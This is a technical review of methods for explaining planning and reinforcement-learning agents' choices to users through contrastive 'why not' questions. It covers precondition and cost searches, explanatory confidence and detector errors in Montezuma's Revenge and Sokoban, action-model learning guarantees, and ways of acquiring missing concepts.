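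"Has a sword" starts as a candidate because Joe has no sword when the foil fails. The first time Joe walks left successfully anywhere on the screen rules it out. A user who suspected that a missing item was to blame would therefore get a different answer, although a sword would have saved Joe. The answer is correct for the first screen, but a user who relies on it later in the game will be wrong about what Joe can do once he has a sword.

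*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for agents that work with people, suggests setting the boundary at some distance from the states on the plan or the foil. The distance can be how much the states' contents differ, or the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other. Counting actions seems more natural for game memory, where a difference of a few bytes may mean a new position or just a changed timer. Sreedharan and Kambhampati add that the system could choose the region better if it knew why the user was asking. For example, the clause about the sword is useful to someone learning the game but not to someone who only wants to get past this screen.

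A small region tends to give short answers because it contains few exceptions, but it also contains fewer states that could separate the real precondition from facts that merely coincide with it. A large region exposes these coincidences, but each exception it adds may require an "or" in the precondition or a concept the user has not supplied.

### Explaining a foil that costs more

When the foil works but costs too much, there may be no single step to blame. The system could show the exact cost of each step, but the user would still not know why one of them costs 500. Sreedharan and colleagues look for a rule that links the cost to the user's facts. For a set of facts K and an action a, they define the abstract cost function

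cost_abs(K, a) = min { cost(s, a) : K ⊆ C(s) }

where s ranges over the states that the local model covers. If the result is k, then a costs at least k whenever all the facts in K hold. Adding a fact to K can only leave this minimum unchanged or raise it, because fewer states then qualify. An average would be easier to estimate accurately, but it would not justify the words "at least".

An explanation assigns a set of facts Kᵢ to each action aᵢ of the foil. All the facts in Kᵢ must be true when the foil reaches that action, and together the sets must satisfy

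Σᵢ cost_abs(Kᵢ, aᵢ) > cost(I, π)

The right-hand side is the total cost of the agent's plan, which the system can demonstrate by running the plan. Each term on the left is a lower bound on the cost of one step of the user's alternative, so the alternative must cost more than the plan. Among all the sets that satisfy the inequality, the ideal explanation uses the fewest facts in total.

Finding the ideal explanation would mean choosing the sets for all the steps jointly. The published search is greedy and works as follows:

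1. Allow at most m facts per step, starting with m = 1.
2. At each step of the foil, look at the sets of up to m facts that are true there. Estimate each set's abstract cost by sampling states, and pick the set with the highest estimate.
3. Add up the estimates. If the total exceeds the cost of the plan, return the sets and their costs.
4. Otherwise increase m by one and go back to step 2. If m has reached the number of concepts, the vocabulary is incomplete.

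Suppose that in Sokoban a push from a pink cell costs 10 and every other action costs 1. The agent's plan goes round the pink cell in eight steps and costs 8. The user proposes a shorter route with five steps, one of which is a push from the pink cell. With m = 1, the search might produce this:

| Foil action | Fact chosen | Lowest cost sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Move up | Empty cell above | 1 |
| Move right | Empty cell on the right | 1 |
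| Push right | On a pink cell | 10 |
| Push right | Box on the right | 1 |
| Push right | Box on the right | 1 |

The box was also on the right during the high-cost push, but the samples included pushes from ordinary cells with the box on the right, so that fact only supports a cost of at least 1. Being on a pink cell supports a cost of at least 10. The total is 14, which is more than 8, so the search stops.

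The 10 alone is more than the whole plan costs, so the system would need to mention only the third step. But the greedy search attaches at least one fact to every step and raises the limit for all the steps at once, so its explanation may contain more facts than necessary. The extra ones would be easy to drop afterwards.

Now suppose that pushing from a pink cell is expensive only while a switch is off. Some pushes from a pink cell cost 1, and so do some pushes with the switch off, so no single fact guarantees a cost above 1. The total for m = 1 is only 5, so the search goes on to pairs of facts and finds that a push from a pink cell with the switch off costs at least 10.

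### When "at least" is too strong

The true abstract cost is the minimum over all the states in the region that contain the facts in K. The search takes the minimum over only the states it sampled, which can't be lower than the true minimum. So if the detectors are right, the estimate is either correct or too high. The explanation "costs at least 10" may be false because the search missed a state where the action costs 1.

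In the Sokoban example, suppose there was also a wall below the player during the high-cost push. If only three of the sampled pushes to the right had a wall below the player, and all three were from pink cells, the search would estimate that pushing right with a wall below costs at least 10. If a tenth of the pushes made when certain facts hold are low-cost, three independent samples have a 73% chance of missing all of them, and ten samples have a 35% chance.

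The greedy search makes this worse because it compares many combinations of facts and picks the set with the highest estimate. Unusual combinations appear in few samples, so their estimates are the most likely to be too high. Larger sets are riskier than smaller ones for the same reason.

An estimate that is too high can make the general rule wrong, which matters if the user relies on it for the next plan. The conclusion about the foil still holds, because the system found the foil's cost by running it. A simple safeguard would be to include the foil's own states in the sample. The facts in Kᵢ hold in the state where the foil takes action aᵢ, so the estimate for that step could not exceed the step's actual cost. This would not catch the false rule about the wall, because that push did cost 10.

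Detector errors can raise or lower the estimate. If a detector misses a fact in a low-cost state, that state is left out of the minimum and the estimate may rise. If it wrongly reports the fact in a low-cost state, the estimate falls, and a single false alarm for "on a pink cell" could turn the 10 into a 1 and hide the right answer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* recommends underestimating the observed costs when the detectors are unreliable, although this makes explanations larger than necessary. Underestimating makes a claim of "at least" safer, but lowering a 10 to an 8 is not enough if the true minimum is 1.

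### How much work the cost search does

Sreedharan and colleagues bound the search by O(|V| × |π_f| × L), where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, |π_f| is the number of actions in the foil and L is the sampling budget. This matches the search's loops because the limit m can rise to |V|, each round goes through every action in the foil, and each action needs up to L samples. The bound is correct for the number of sampled states, provided that all the sets at one step share the same samples.

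The search has to compare sets of facts, and if n facts hold in a state, there are n!/(m!(n − m)!) sets of size m. The Sokoban variant with pink cells had 32 concepts and their negations, so 32 facts hold in every state. These form 32 single facts, 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, and about 4.3 billion sets of all sizes. In the worst case, the computation therefore grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary, even though the number of simulator calls does not.

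For the experiments, the researchers sped up the search by storing results. The first time an action came up with a given m, the program calculated the lowest cost for every set of m facts, and later steps with the same action reused those values. This avoids repeated work but does not reduce the number of sets. In both Sokoban variants, the cost of a push depended on a single fact, so the search could stop at m = 1. A task in which costs depend on four or five facts at once would need a better way to choose sets.

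### Results on Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

The researchers tested the precondition search on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge. On the first screen, where the original plan led to the key, the three foils had Joe either move right instead of jumping right, walk left over an edge instead of taking the ladder, or walk left into the skull instead of jumping over it. On the fourth screen, where the plan was to get across, the foil had Joe move down instead of waiting.

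The researchers used the version of the search that allows for detector errors, which dropped a candidate when the probability of its being a precondition fell below 0.01. In all four cases, the search narrowed the candidates to the one they expected before using up its 500-step budget. The system was much less confident in these answers than its four correct results might suggest, with confidence averaging about 50% for the three foils on the first screen.

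The Sokoban variants had one box and one target. The player could move or push in each of four directions, or do nothing. A push cost 10 with the switch off in one variant and from a pink cell in the other. Every other action cost 1. The researchers chose one foil for each variant. They collected states in 1,000 episodes of random actions that started from states on the foil, and ran the cost search with a budget of 750. The search found the expected explanation both times.

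These results are very unlikely to be luck, since picking one of the ten absent facts at random would get all four Montezuma foils right only once in 10,000 tries. But six questions are too few to estimate how often the method fails. A method that failed on a quarter of all questions would still get all six right about 18% of the time.

The tests also favoured the method. The researchers wrote the Montezuma vocabularies, so these always contained the right answer. The Sokoban test is more convincing in this respect because the concepts came from players, but the researchers designed the cost rules, and each rule depended on a single fact that players could see on the screen. Neither test included a precondition with an "or" in it or a cost that depends on two facts together, which is where the search has the most sets to compare and is most likely to overstate a cost.

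### Reward decomposition and expected consequences

Other methods answer the same kind of question without building a planning model. Reward decomposition splits the agent's reward into named types and keeps them apart. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game, where damage to enemies earns a positive reward and damage to allies a negative one. If R_c is the reward of type c, then

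R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

During training, the agent receives each type of reward separately and learns an action-value Q_c for each. It still picks the action with the highest total value. In a deep network, the values can come from separate output branches that share the lower layers, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes. Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning, and later began using the separate values as explanations.

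To explain why the agent attacked instead of retreating, the system subtracts the values for retreating from those for attacking. Suppose the differences are +18 for damage to enemies, −9 for damage to allies and +2 for territory, which total +11 in favour of attacking. A shorter version, called the minimal sufficient explanation, gives the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here damage to enemies is enough, since 18 is more than 9.

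These numbers are part of the agent's own calculation, so they are closer to a process account than a precondition learned afterwards. But someone has to define the reward types before training, and the method can't be added to an agent already trained on a single total reward. The reward types also describe what the agent gains or loses, not the facts that cause it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the decomposition might show that walking left scores badly on "staying alive", but it would not identify the skull as the reason. Q_c(s, a) also applies only if the agent returns to its own policy after action a, while a user's foil may depart from that policy at many steps.

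*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2021) stays closer to the user's concepts. Its agent predicts human-chosen features of the future and computes its action-values from those predictions. The system can then explain why the agent prefers one action to another by comparing the features predicted for each. These features are used in the decision itself, but, as with reward decomposition, they have to be built in from the start.

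Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah's method from 2017 works with a finished policy and uses trained detectors, as Sreedharan and colleagues do. If a user asks why the agent did not take some action, the method describes the states in which the agent does take it. From this, a user could learn that the agent walks left only when no skull is nearby, but not what would happen if it walked left anyway.

That is the gap which van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, set out to fill. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The system turns this foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action-values:

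Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t holds the values the agent has learned, and Q_I favours the actions the user asked about and fades with distance from the current state. The system then simulates both policies for a number of steps, following the most probable transitions. Detectors translate the states into concepts such as "next to a wall" and the results of the actions into outcomes such as "in a trap". The designer has marked each outcome as good or bad. The explanation consists of the concepts and outcomes that appear on one path but not the other.

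Such an explanation can show that the user's route ends beside the monster. But the difference between two paths includes facts that had no influence on the outcome, and the method doesn't test which facts mattered. The precondition search does test this, by trying the action in other states. However, it requires the user to spell out the foil action by action, whereas van der Waa and colleagues' method can accept an instruction like "go right until you hit a wall".

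## How sure the system can be of an explanation

The search can only build an explanation from the concepts the user supplies, and people tend to name the facts they already think are important. Suppose a user suspects that Joe can't walk left because he has no key. If Joe happened to be holding the key in the few sampled states where walking left worked, the search could return "holding the key" as the missing precondition. The user would see their suspicion confirmed, with no sign that the answer rested on a handful of samples. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from users' concepts can easily feed confirmation bias in this way.

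Their safeguard is explanatory confidence, the estimated probability that a learned precondition or cost statement is true of the internal model. The system gives an explanation only if its confidence is above a threshold. Been Kim and colleagues had used significance tests to reject unlikely explanations of image classifiers. Unlike the accept-or-reject result of such a test, a probability can be weighed against the harm of a wrong explanation. Even with a confidence of 1, the explanation would describe only the task, and the agent might still have acted for some other reason.

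### How each sample changes the probability

The calculation starts with a prior probability that concept c is a precondition of the action. Each sampled state where the action works then provides some evidence. If c is a precondition, it must hold in that state. If it isn't, it may still hold there by chance. Sreedharan and his co-authors assume that an irrelevant fact is as common in states where the action works as it is anywhere else, so this chance is p(c), the share of all sampled states where c holds. When the action works and c is present, Bayes' rule gives

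P(not)_new = p(c)·P(not) / (p(c)·P(not) + P(is))

where P(is) and P(not) are the probabilities, before this sample, that c is and is not a precondition. P(is) has no factor in front of it because a precondition is certain to be present when the action works.

Each such sample multiplies the odds, P(is)/P(not), by 1/p(c). If the detectors are perfect, a single state where the action works without c reduces the odds to zero.

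If a fact holds in 20% of states and has a prior of 0.5, each sample multiplies the odds by 5, so the probability rises to 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99 over three samples. For a fact that holds in 99.95% of states, 500 samples raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.56, and reaching 0.95 would take about 5,900. Such a fact is true nearly every time an action in the game succeeds, so seeing it again adds very little evidence.

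### Why the confidence was so low in Montezuma's Revenge

Besides the six foils already described, the researchers ran the precondition search on a version of Sokoban in which the player can push the box only while the switch is on. The search found the expected answer to all seven questions. The paper states a confidence for six of them, and the values differ widely:

| Question | Reported confidence |
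|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, first screen, three foils | 0.5044 on average |
| Montezuma's Revenge, fourth screen | 0.8604 |
| Sokoban, cost depends on the switch | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban, cost depends on pink cells | 0.998 |

The paper's main text gives the lowest confidence as 0.511, for one of the foils on the first screen. An average of 0.5044 can't be lower than the lowest value, so although both figures are close to 0.5, either they come from different runs or at least one is wrong.

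Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the low values to how common the missing preconditions were. All three on the first screen were negations, and negations in this game were true in 79.4% to 99.95% of the sampled states. The paper doesn't state the prior. If it was 0.5, the whole search multiplied the odds by only about 1.02, as 35 successful samples would for the most common negation. For the least common one, 20 successful samples would have been enough to reach a probability of 0.99.

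A confidence of 0.50 also understates the evidence for these answers. On one of the foils, the search had ruled out every rival after about 100 samples, but the formula doesn't reflect this. It evaluates one concept at a time and uses only the states where the action works, so it leaves out the failure that prompted the question. If the vocabulary is complete, at least one of the facts absent at that failure must be a precondition.

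Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, do use failures this way. For each failed action, their program lists the facts that were absent and removes any that a successful execution rules out. If only one fact is left on a list, that fact must be a precondition.

The same reasoning can be added to the probabilities. Ten facts were absent in each failing state, and the search dropped nine of them because each had a probability below 0.01. Treating the candidates as independent, the probability that at least one of the ten is a precondition is at most

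1 − (1 − 0.5044) × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.547

Given that one of the candidates must be the missing precondition, the remaining candidate has a probability of at least 0.5044/0.547, or 0.92. This figure depends heavily on the vocabulary being complete. If there were an even chance that the foil lacked a precondition the user had never named, it would fall to 0.65.

The system could also gather better evidence than random walks provide by trying to walk left in the 546 states that served as positive examples of "skull on the left", since "skull not on the left" is false in all of them. A single success would rule out that precondition, and failures in many otherwise ordinary positions would support it far more strongly than the same number of successes elsewhere. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026)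 presents a learning method that makes this kind of choice. The method simulates several sequences of actions and begins executing the one for which its competing hypotheses' predictions differ most.

### Allowing for detector errors

So far we have assumed perfect detectors. With real ones, strict elimination deletes the true precondition the first time its detector misses it in a state where the action works. If a detector misses its concept 0.28% of the time, the average error rate in the Montezuma experiments, the chance of deleting the true precondition is 24% over 100 independent successful samples and 75% over 500.

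Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat the detector's output as evidence about the concept. Let m be the probability that the detector misses c when it is present, f the probability that it reports c when it is absent, and p the share of states where c holds. In a state where the action works, the probability of each output is:

| Detector output | If c is a precondition | If c is not a precondition |
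|---|---|---|
| c present | 1 − m | p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f |
| c absent | m | pm + (1 − p)(1 − f) |

The update multiplies the odds by the value in the middle column divided by the value in the right-hand column. The search drops a candidate only when its probability falls below a threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments. With m = f = 0 and a threshold of zero, this becomes the strict elimination search.

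Suppose a true precondition holds in 20% of states and its detector is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. From a prior of 0.5, one miss lowers the probability that it is a precondition to 0.012, just above the threshold, and three correct detections then raise it to 0.58. Two misses at the start would remove it permanently, because the search never restores a candidate it has dropped.

The researchers estimated the error rates from the detectors' test sets, where some detectors made no errors. If the system uses an estimate of m = 0, a single miss is again enough to rule out a correct explanation. A typical Montezuma detector had about 180 positive test examples, and a detector that really misses 1.6% of the time would still get all of them right in one test out of 20. Setting a small minimum value for m would be safer.

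Detector errors are a particular problem for very common facts. If an irrelevant fact holds in 99.95% of states and its detector is again wrong 1% of the time, about 20 out of every 21 "absent" outputs are mistakes. Each "absent" output therefore rightly lowers the odds that the fact is relevant by only about 5%. But a real counterexample, which should be decisive, lowers them no further.

### Confidence in a cost

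The calculation for costs has the same form. Let p_k be the share of all the action's executions that cost at least k. For an irrelevant fact, the researchers assume that the action costs at least k just as often when the fact holds as it does in general. When the fact holds and the action costs at least k, the probability of the statement "a costs at least k whenever c holds" becomes

P(yes)_new = P(yes) / (P(yes) + p_k·P(no))

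where P(yes) and P(no) are the earlier probabilities that the statement is true and false. If one push in five costs 10, each costly push with the fact present multiplies the odds by 5. Five such pushes take a prior of 0.5 above 0.999, so it isn't surprising that the Sokoban values were so high.

False alarms weaken this evidence. Suppose the fact holds in 1% of states and the detector is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. Half of its reports are then false alarms. The full formula accounts for these and multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 5.

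A more serious problem is that the search sets k to the lowest cost it has sampled for the chosen facts, so with perfect detectors no sample can contradict the statement. The formula also doesn't correct for the search choosing the fact with the highest minimum cost. If one push in five costs 10, an irrelevant fact that appears in three sampled pushes has a 0.8% chance of appearing only in those that cost 10. With 32 such facts, the chance that this happens for at least one is 23% if they are independent, and the formula would still give that fact a confidence of 0.99. Part of the problem is the prior of 0.5, which assumes that every fact is as likely to matter as not. A lower prior would help, and so would testing the chosen statement on fresh samples.

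### Testing the assumptions

Sreedharan and his co-authors checked two of their assumptions on the Sokoban variants, using 10,000 episodes of random actions starting from states on the original plan.

The assumption about irrelevant facts was tested by comparing how often each fact held in states where an action worked with how often it held in all sampled states. The largest difference was 0.018, for the action of pushing up and the fact "empty cell above". The average difference was below 0.005 for every action.

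These differences are small, but they can compound when multiplied over many samples. Suppose an irrelevant fact holds in 95% of all states and in 96.8% of those where the action works. After 100 successful samples that all contain the fact, the system would report a confidence of 0.994, when the correct figure is 0.963. The check also covered only Sokoban. In Montezuma's Revenge, Joe can't walk left while on a ladder, so any fact that is more common on platforms than on ladders will be over-represented in states where walking left works.

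The cost assumption held less well. The share of pushes that cost 10 in states with a particular irrelevant fact differed from the share in all states by up to 0.11, and by between 0.04 and 0.05 on average. For the variant with pink cells, the researchers left out facts about those cells because these facts were strongly correlated with the true cause. That was reasonable for testing irrelevant facts, but those are the facts the search is most likely to mistake for the cause.

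The experiments also assumed that the concepts were independent. The researchers didn't test this, since many of the users' concepts were plainly correlated and some described the same thing. In the variant with the switch, for example, the switch cell is pink exactly when the switch is on, so a user could name both "switch on" and "switch cell is pink", and both would receive high confidence.

The paper's general formula replaces p(c) with the probability of c given all the other concepts in the state. This doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. If the switch is on, the cell is certain to be pink, so seeing pink adds no evidence, and vice versa. The system's confidence in each fact would therefore never move from its prior. A better calculation would compare whole sets of preconditions, so the system could be sure that one of the two facts matters without having to decide which.

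Finally, multiplying the odds once for every sample assumes the samples are independent, but states from the same random walk are not. If three samples of a fact with p(c) = 0.2 come from almost the same position, the right confidence is closer to 0.83, the value for one sample, than to 0.99, the value for three independent samples.

### When to stay silent

Someone has to choose the threshold for giving an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest deriving it from the expected loss, which can include both the mistakes a user makes because of a false explanation and the trust they lose in the system. Suppose a correct explanation is worth B, a false one does harm L, and saying nothing counts as zero. With confidence q, explaining is worthwhile if

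qB > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L/(B + L)

If a false explanation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.9. Of the six questions with a stated confidence, the system would have answered only the two about Sokoban costs. It would have withheld its answers to the four about Montezuma's Revenge, although all four were correct. Sreedharan and Kambhampati mention that the system could instead show the user its uncertainty. This seems better where the user can easily test the answer, for instance by trying the action in the game.

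The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about nine out of ten explanations with a confidence of 0.9 should be true. Seven questions are too few to establish this. Given the six confidences the paper states, a perfectly calibrated system would get all six answers right about 11% of the time, so the results are compatible with good calibration but also with confidence that is much too low on the first screen.

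### Guarantees for learned action models

Research on learning planning models offers firmer guarantees, though mostly of a different kind. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, start from a set of successful plans in which every fact is visible. They take an action's preconditions to be all the facts that held every time it occurred. The real preconditions must be among these, so the learned model is what they call safe, meaning that any plan that works in the model also works in reality.

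A safe model may demand too much and miss plans that would have worked. Stern and Juba limit this risk with a theorem. It is enough to observe

N ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

plans, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and d the largest number of values a variable can take. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner can solve new problems from the same source with probability at least 1 − ε. For the eight actions and 18 yes-or-no concepts of the Sokoban variant with the switch, and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 2,800 plans. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the safety guarantee to actions with slots for objects, and Juba and Stern, in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, extend the approach to tasks that involve chance.

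A method that guarantees safe plans can still give false explanations, so safety is the wrong guarantee for an explainer. In one of Stern and Juba's examples, a truck drives from A to B and picks up a package there. After seeing only this plan, their method requires the package to be at B before the truck can leave A. This requirement can rule out plans that would work, but it can't cause a plan to fail. However, the explanation "the truck can't leave because the package isn't at B" would be false.

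An explainer needs proof that a particular fact is a precondition. The algorithm in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) can provide it by tracking the largest and smallest sets of preconditions that agree with all the observations. When an action succeeds, the algorithm removes any facts that were absent from the largest set. When an action fails, the algorithm finds each smallest set that would have allowed it and adds one of the absent facts that could still be a precondition. Any fact that ends up in all the smallest sets must be a precondition. Given enough observations, the largest and smallest sets converge to the true model. Like Stern and Juba, Aineto and Scala assume that every observed fact is correct and that the variables are sufficient to describe the task.

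A more recent bound, from *SkillWrapper* (2025), comes closer to what an explainer needs. *SkillWrapper* learns symbolic models of a robot's skills and limits the probability that the learned model wrongly rules out a possible transition, which is the kind of error a false precondition causes. The bound also allows for correlated samples by counting only one transition in every k towards the effective sample size and adding a term for the remaining dependence. But it limits only the model's average error. A false precondition that holds in 99.95% of states can rule out at most 0.05% of transitions, so a model could meet an error limit of 1% and still produce that precondition as an explanation.

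Other methods give up certainty to cope with noise. Lamanna and Serafini (2024), in *Action Model Learning from Noisy Traces*, calculate the probability that each fact is a precondition or an effect of an action, which is close to a measure of confidence in an explanation. Jewett and colleagues instead compare whole conditions, which the correlated Sokoban concepts would require. Each wrong prediction lowers a condition's probability by a fixed factor, and so does each extra fact in the condition. For preconditions, their method learns from failures as well as successes. Its performance declined gradually as they corrupted up to 40% of the observations, while the rival methods got much worse. On a real robot arm with about 5% noise, it learned models that solved all 15 test tasks.

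These results show that the learned models are useful for planning. Jewett and colleagues count completed tasks, and Lamanna and Serafini measure how well their models match the original and solve new problems. Neither measure shows whether preconditions given a probability of 0.9 are real 90% of the time. Sokoban would be a good place to test this because its rules are known. Researchers could run several hundred foils and compare the confidence of each answer with whether it was right.

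## When the user's concepts are not enough

The explainer can sometimes detect that its vocabulary is too small because it can run the agent's internal model. Sreedharan and Kambhampati see this as an advantage over agents that have to make decisions using the user's concepts. The precondition search detects the problem when successful executions have ruled out every fact that was absent at the failure. The cost search detects it when even the full list of facts at every step can't account for the foil's higher cost.

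### What an alarm can mean

An empty list of candidate concepts doesn't prove that the user's vocabulary lacks the right one. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments of Sreedharan and colleagues, detector errors sometimes emptied the list even though the right concept was in the vocabulary.

The list can also end up empty when the user has supplied both of the facts that matter but no "or" joins them. Joe needs only one of "skull not on the left" and "has a sword", so a search that covers the whole game can rule out both.

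To tell these cases apart, the system could look for a sampled state that has exactly the same facts as the failing state but in which the action works. If the detectors are right about both states, no combination of the existing concepts can distinguish them, so a concept must be missing.

If there is no lookalike, some combination of facts will always fit the samples. Ten of the twenty facts are absent when Joe fails, and the clause "at least one of these ten facts holds" is false only in states that look exactly like that one, so it is true in every success that isn't a lookalike. The clause is worthless as an explanation because the user learns only that something would have to be different. A sensible system would therefore try clauses of two or three facts and treat the need for longer ones as a sign that a concept is missing.

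The user can check for detector errors by looking at the states themselves. For example, if a fact was detected in 199 of 200 successes, the system could show the user the one exception before discarding that fact.

The cost alarm is less ambiguous. Once the vocabulary includes negations, the full list of facts at a step covers every possible combination of the user's concepts. If the minimum costs given those facts still add up to no more than the plan's cost, then for at least one step of the foil, the same action must cost less in another state with the same listed facts. This means that either a concept is missing or a detector is wrong.

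However, the cost alarm may rarely go off. The 18 concepts in the Sokoban variant with the switch allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different descriptions of a state. Most of these never occur, but the search sampled only 750 states. Once it reaches long lists of facts, the foil's own state may be the only sample that matches a list, and that list then appears to guarantee the full cost. The user would get a long and useless explanation instead of an alarm.

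### Gaps that raise no alarm

Something that tends to accompany a missing concept can hide the fact that the concept is missing. Suppose the player in Sokoban can push only while the switch is on, and must cross the switch to enter the right half of the room. The user has named "in the right half" but nothing about the switch. In the foil, the player tries to push in the left half with the switch off, and fails.

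Nearly all the successful pushes in the sample take place in the right half, because a player who gets there has usually just turned the switch on. The exceptions come from players who step on the switch and turn back. If these make up 2% of the successes, there is a 67% chance that 20 independent successful samples will include none of them. The system would then tell the user that pushing works only in the right half.

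It would also have very high confidence. If the player is in the right half in 60% of all sampled states, 20 successful pushes raise the probability that being there is a precondition from a prior of 0.5 to above 0.9999. The formula treats the link between the player's position and successful pushes as evidence for a precondition, but the switch accounts for both.

The samples that the search discards could reveal the mistake. A player who steps on the switch, goes back and crosses it again reaches the right half with the switch off and can't push there. If the system compared these failures with successful pushes from the right half, it would find states with the same facts but different results.

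### Asking for the missing concept

The simplest remedy is to ask the user for more concepts, but Sreedharan and colleagues expect many answers to be irrelevant, so they suggest using a saliency map to direct the question. The system highlights the parts of the failing state that seem important to the agent, asks the user for facts about them, and tests those facts in the search as usual. Used this way, a misleading map mostly wastes the user's time, whereas a map presented as the explanation could leave them with a false belief.

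A saliency map can't highlight a fact that isn't visible on the screen, such as how often the player has visited a cell. It also shows what the agent responds to, which may not be what made the action fail. The user might give a better answer after seeing two similar screens, one where the action failed and one where it worked, and being asked to name a difference that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

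*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) describes an interface in which people name highlighted regions, though for a network that identifies birds. One layer of that network had 4,096 features, too many to name, so the researchers trained a small extra network for each species that reproduced the original network's score from only five features. For each image, they kept the smallest set of features that made up at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species, and highlighted the region behind each one.

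This gave 1,502 highlighted regions in 691 images of 12 species. Five people sorted the regions into groups and named the groups, without having to identify the birds. They could see all the regions for a species at once, move them between groups, and leave out any that made no sense. The explanation for an image was the list of its regions' names, with "other" for unnamed regions.

The participants recognised a concept in a large share of the regions and agreed with one another to a significant extent. The groups could also serve as training examples for new detectors. But Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that a version for planning would need to drop the assumption that every concept belongs to a particular part of the image. In 2021 they still described directed concept acquisition as an open problem.

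### Learning a new concept from one already known

Even after the user has named the missing concept, the system needs examples of it. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, which reduces the number of labelled examples needed by using a causal link between the missing concept and a known one. PRESCA is designed to let users change an agent's behaviour, not to explain it.

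In their test, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank, or it can go into a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for that. It does have "has a broken ladder", and the user knows that the agent must be in the storage area to pick one up. PRESCA proceeds as follows:

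1. The agent acts at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true. It must have been in the storage area just before, so that state is a positive example and needs no label. The system collects 40 of these.
2. It takes short random walks from these states and asks the user to label the states it reaches, on the assumption that a concept that holds in one state usually holds nearby. This continues until it has 100 positive examples.
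3. It asks about randomly chosen states until it has 200 negative examples. Most concepts are rare, so most of these states are negative.
4. It trains a classifier, retrains the agent with a large penalty for entering the storage area, and keeps the new concept for later users.

The whole process took 303 labels, three more than the target of 300. If the states had all been chosen at random and 5% of them had been in the storage area, finding 100 positive examples would have taken about 2,000 labels.

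When the known concept, such as "has a ladder", was further down the causal chain, PRESCA first had to learn the concepts in between. For each of these, the user drew a box around the relevant part of each of 15 images, and the system labelled other images by how closely they matched these examples.

| Links between the known and the new concept | Labels with PRESCA | Boxes drawn | Labels without the boxes |
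|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 303 | – | – |
| 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The retrained agents delivered the ladder and avoided the storage area on all ten maps, while an agent trained on the original reward went through it every time. The "user" was a program that answered every question correctly, so a person's mistakes could raise these numbers.

PRESCA also assumes that the user already knows which concept is missing, but someone who has just asked why Joe can't walk left doesn't know that. Once they have named a concept, an explainer could collect examples as in steps 2 and 3, starting from the lookalike states, because a missing precondition must hold wherever the action works.

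*SYNAPSE* (2024) handles new concepts that depend on other missing concepts. It represents a user's preference as a small program that runs on images. If the user's description mentions a concept outside its library, the system can prompt the user to demonstrate that concept first. It also allows for concepts that differ from person to person, such as how close to a door is too close.

### Which concepts matter for decisions

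Adding concepts doesn't always help, because the search may keep an irrelevant one that fits by coincidence. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) selects a small set of concepts from a larger bank, and the agent makes its decisions through that set. A concept counts as relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions.

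In one example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns a reward at positions 1 and 3. With the concept "even position", the agent can distinguish when to stay from when to move. With the concept "position 3", it can't distinguish position 1 from positions 2 and 4, so it moves on from position 1 when it should stay. The average total reward is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

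To measure how different two states are, the researchers compare their action-values:

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The error ε of a set of concepts is the largest D between any two states that have the same concepts. If V\* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c that of the best policy using only these concepts, then

V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. In other words, an agent loses little by ignoring differences between states that have similar action-values. The guarantee is weak in long tasks, though. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound means something only if ε is below 0.005.

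Their algorithm uses integer programming to pick k concepts. One version provably minimises ε, but the researchers found one of its constraints too pessimistic and relaxed it in the experiments. The proof doesn't apply to the version they tested, because that version minimises the sum of the differences it fails to separate, not the largest one.

They tested it with a quarter of the available concepts and compared it with three simpler selection rules. With perfect detectors, its agents beat the best of these by 159% in a pole-balancing task, 44% in simulated insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing, but they did poorly in Pong. With learned detectors, the algorithm and a variant that allows for detector errors were best or close to best in all four environments tested. On a set of bird images with 312 concepts, the algorithm chose the same 112 that people had selected by hand.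 This is weak evidence for the criterion, because picking the concepts that vary most gave the same set.

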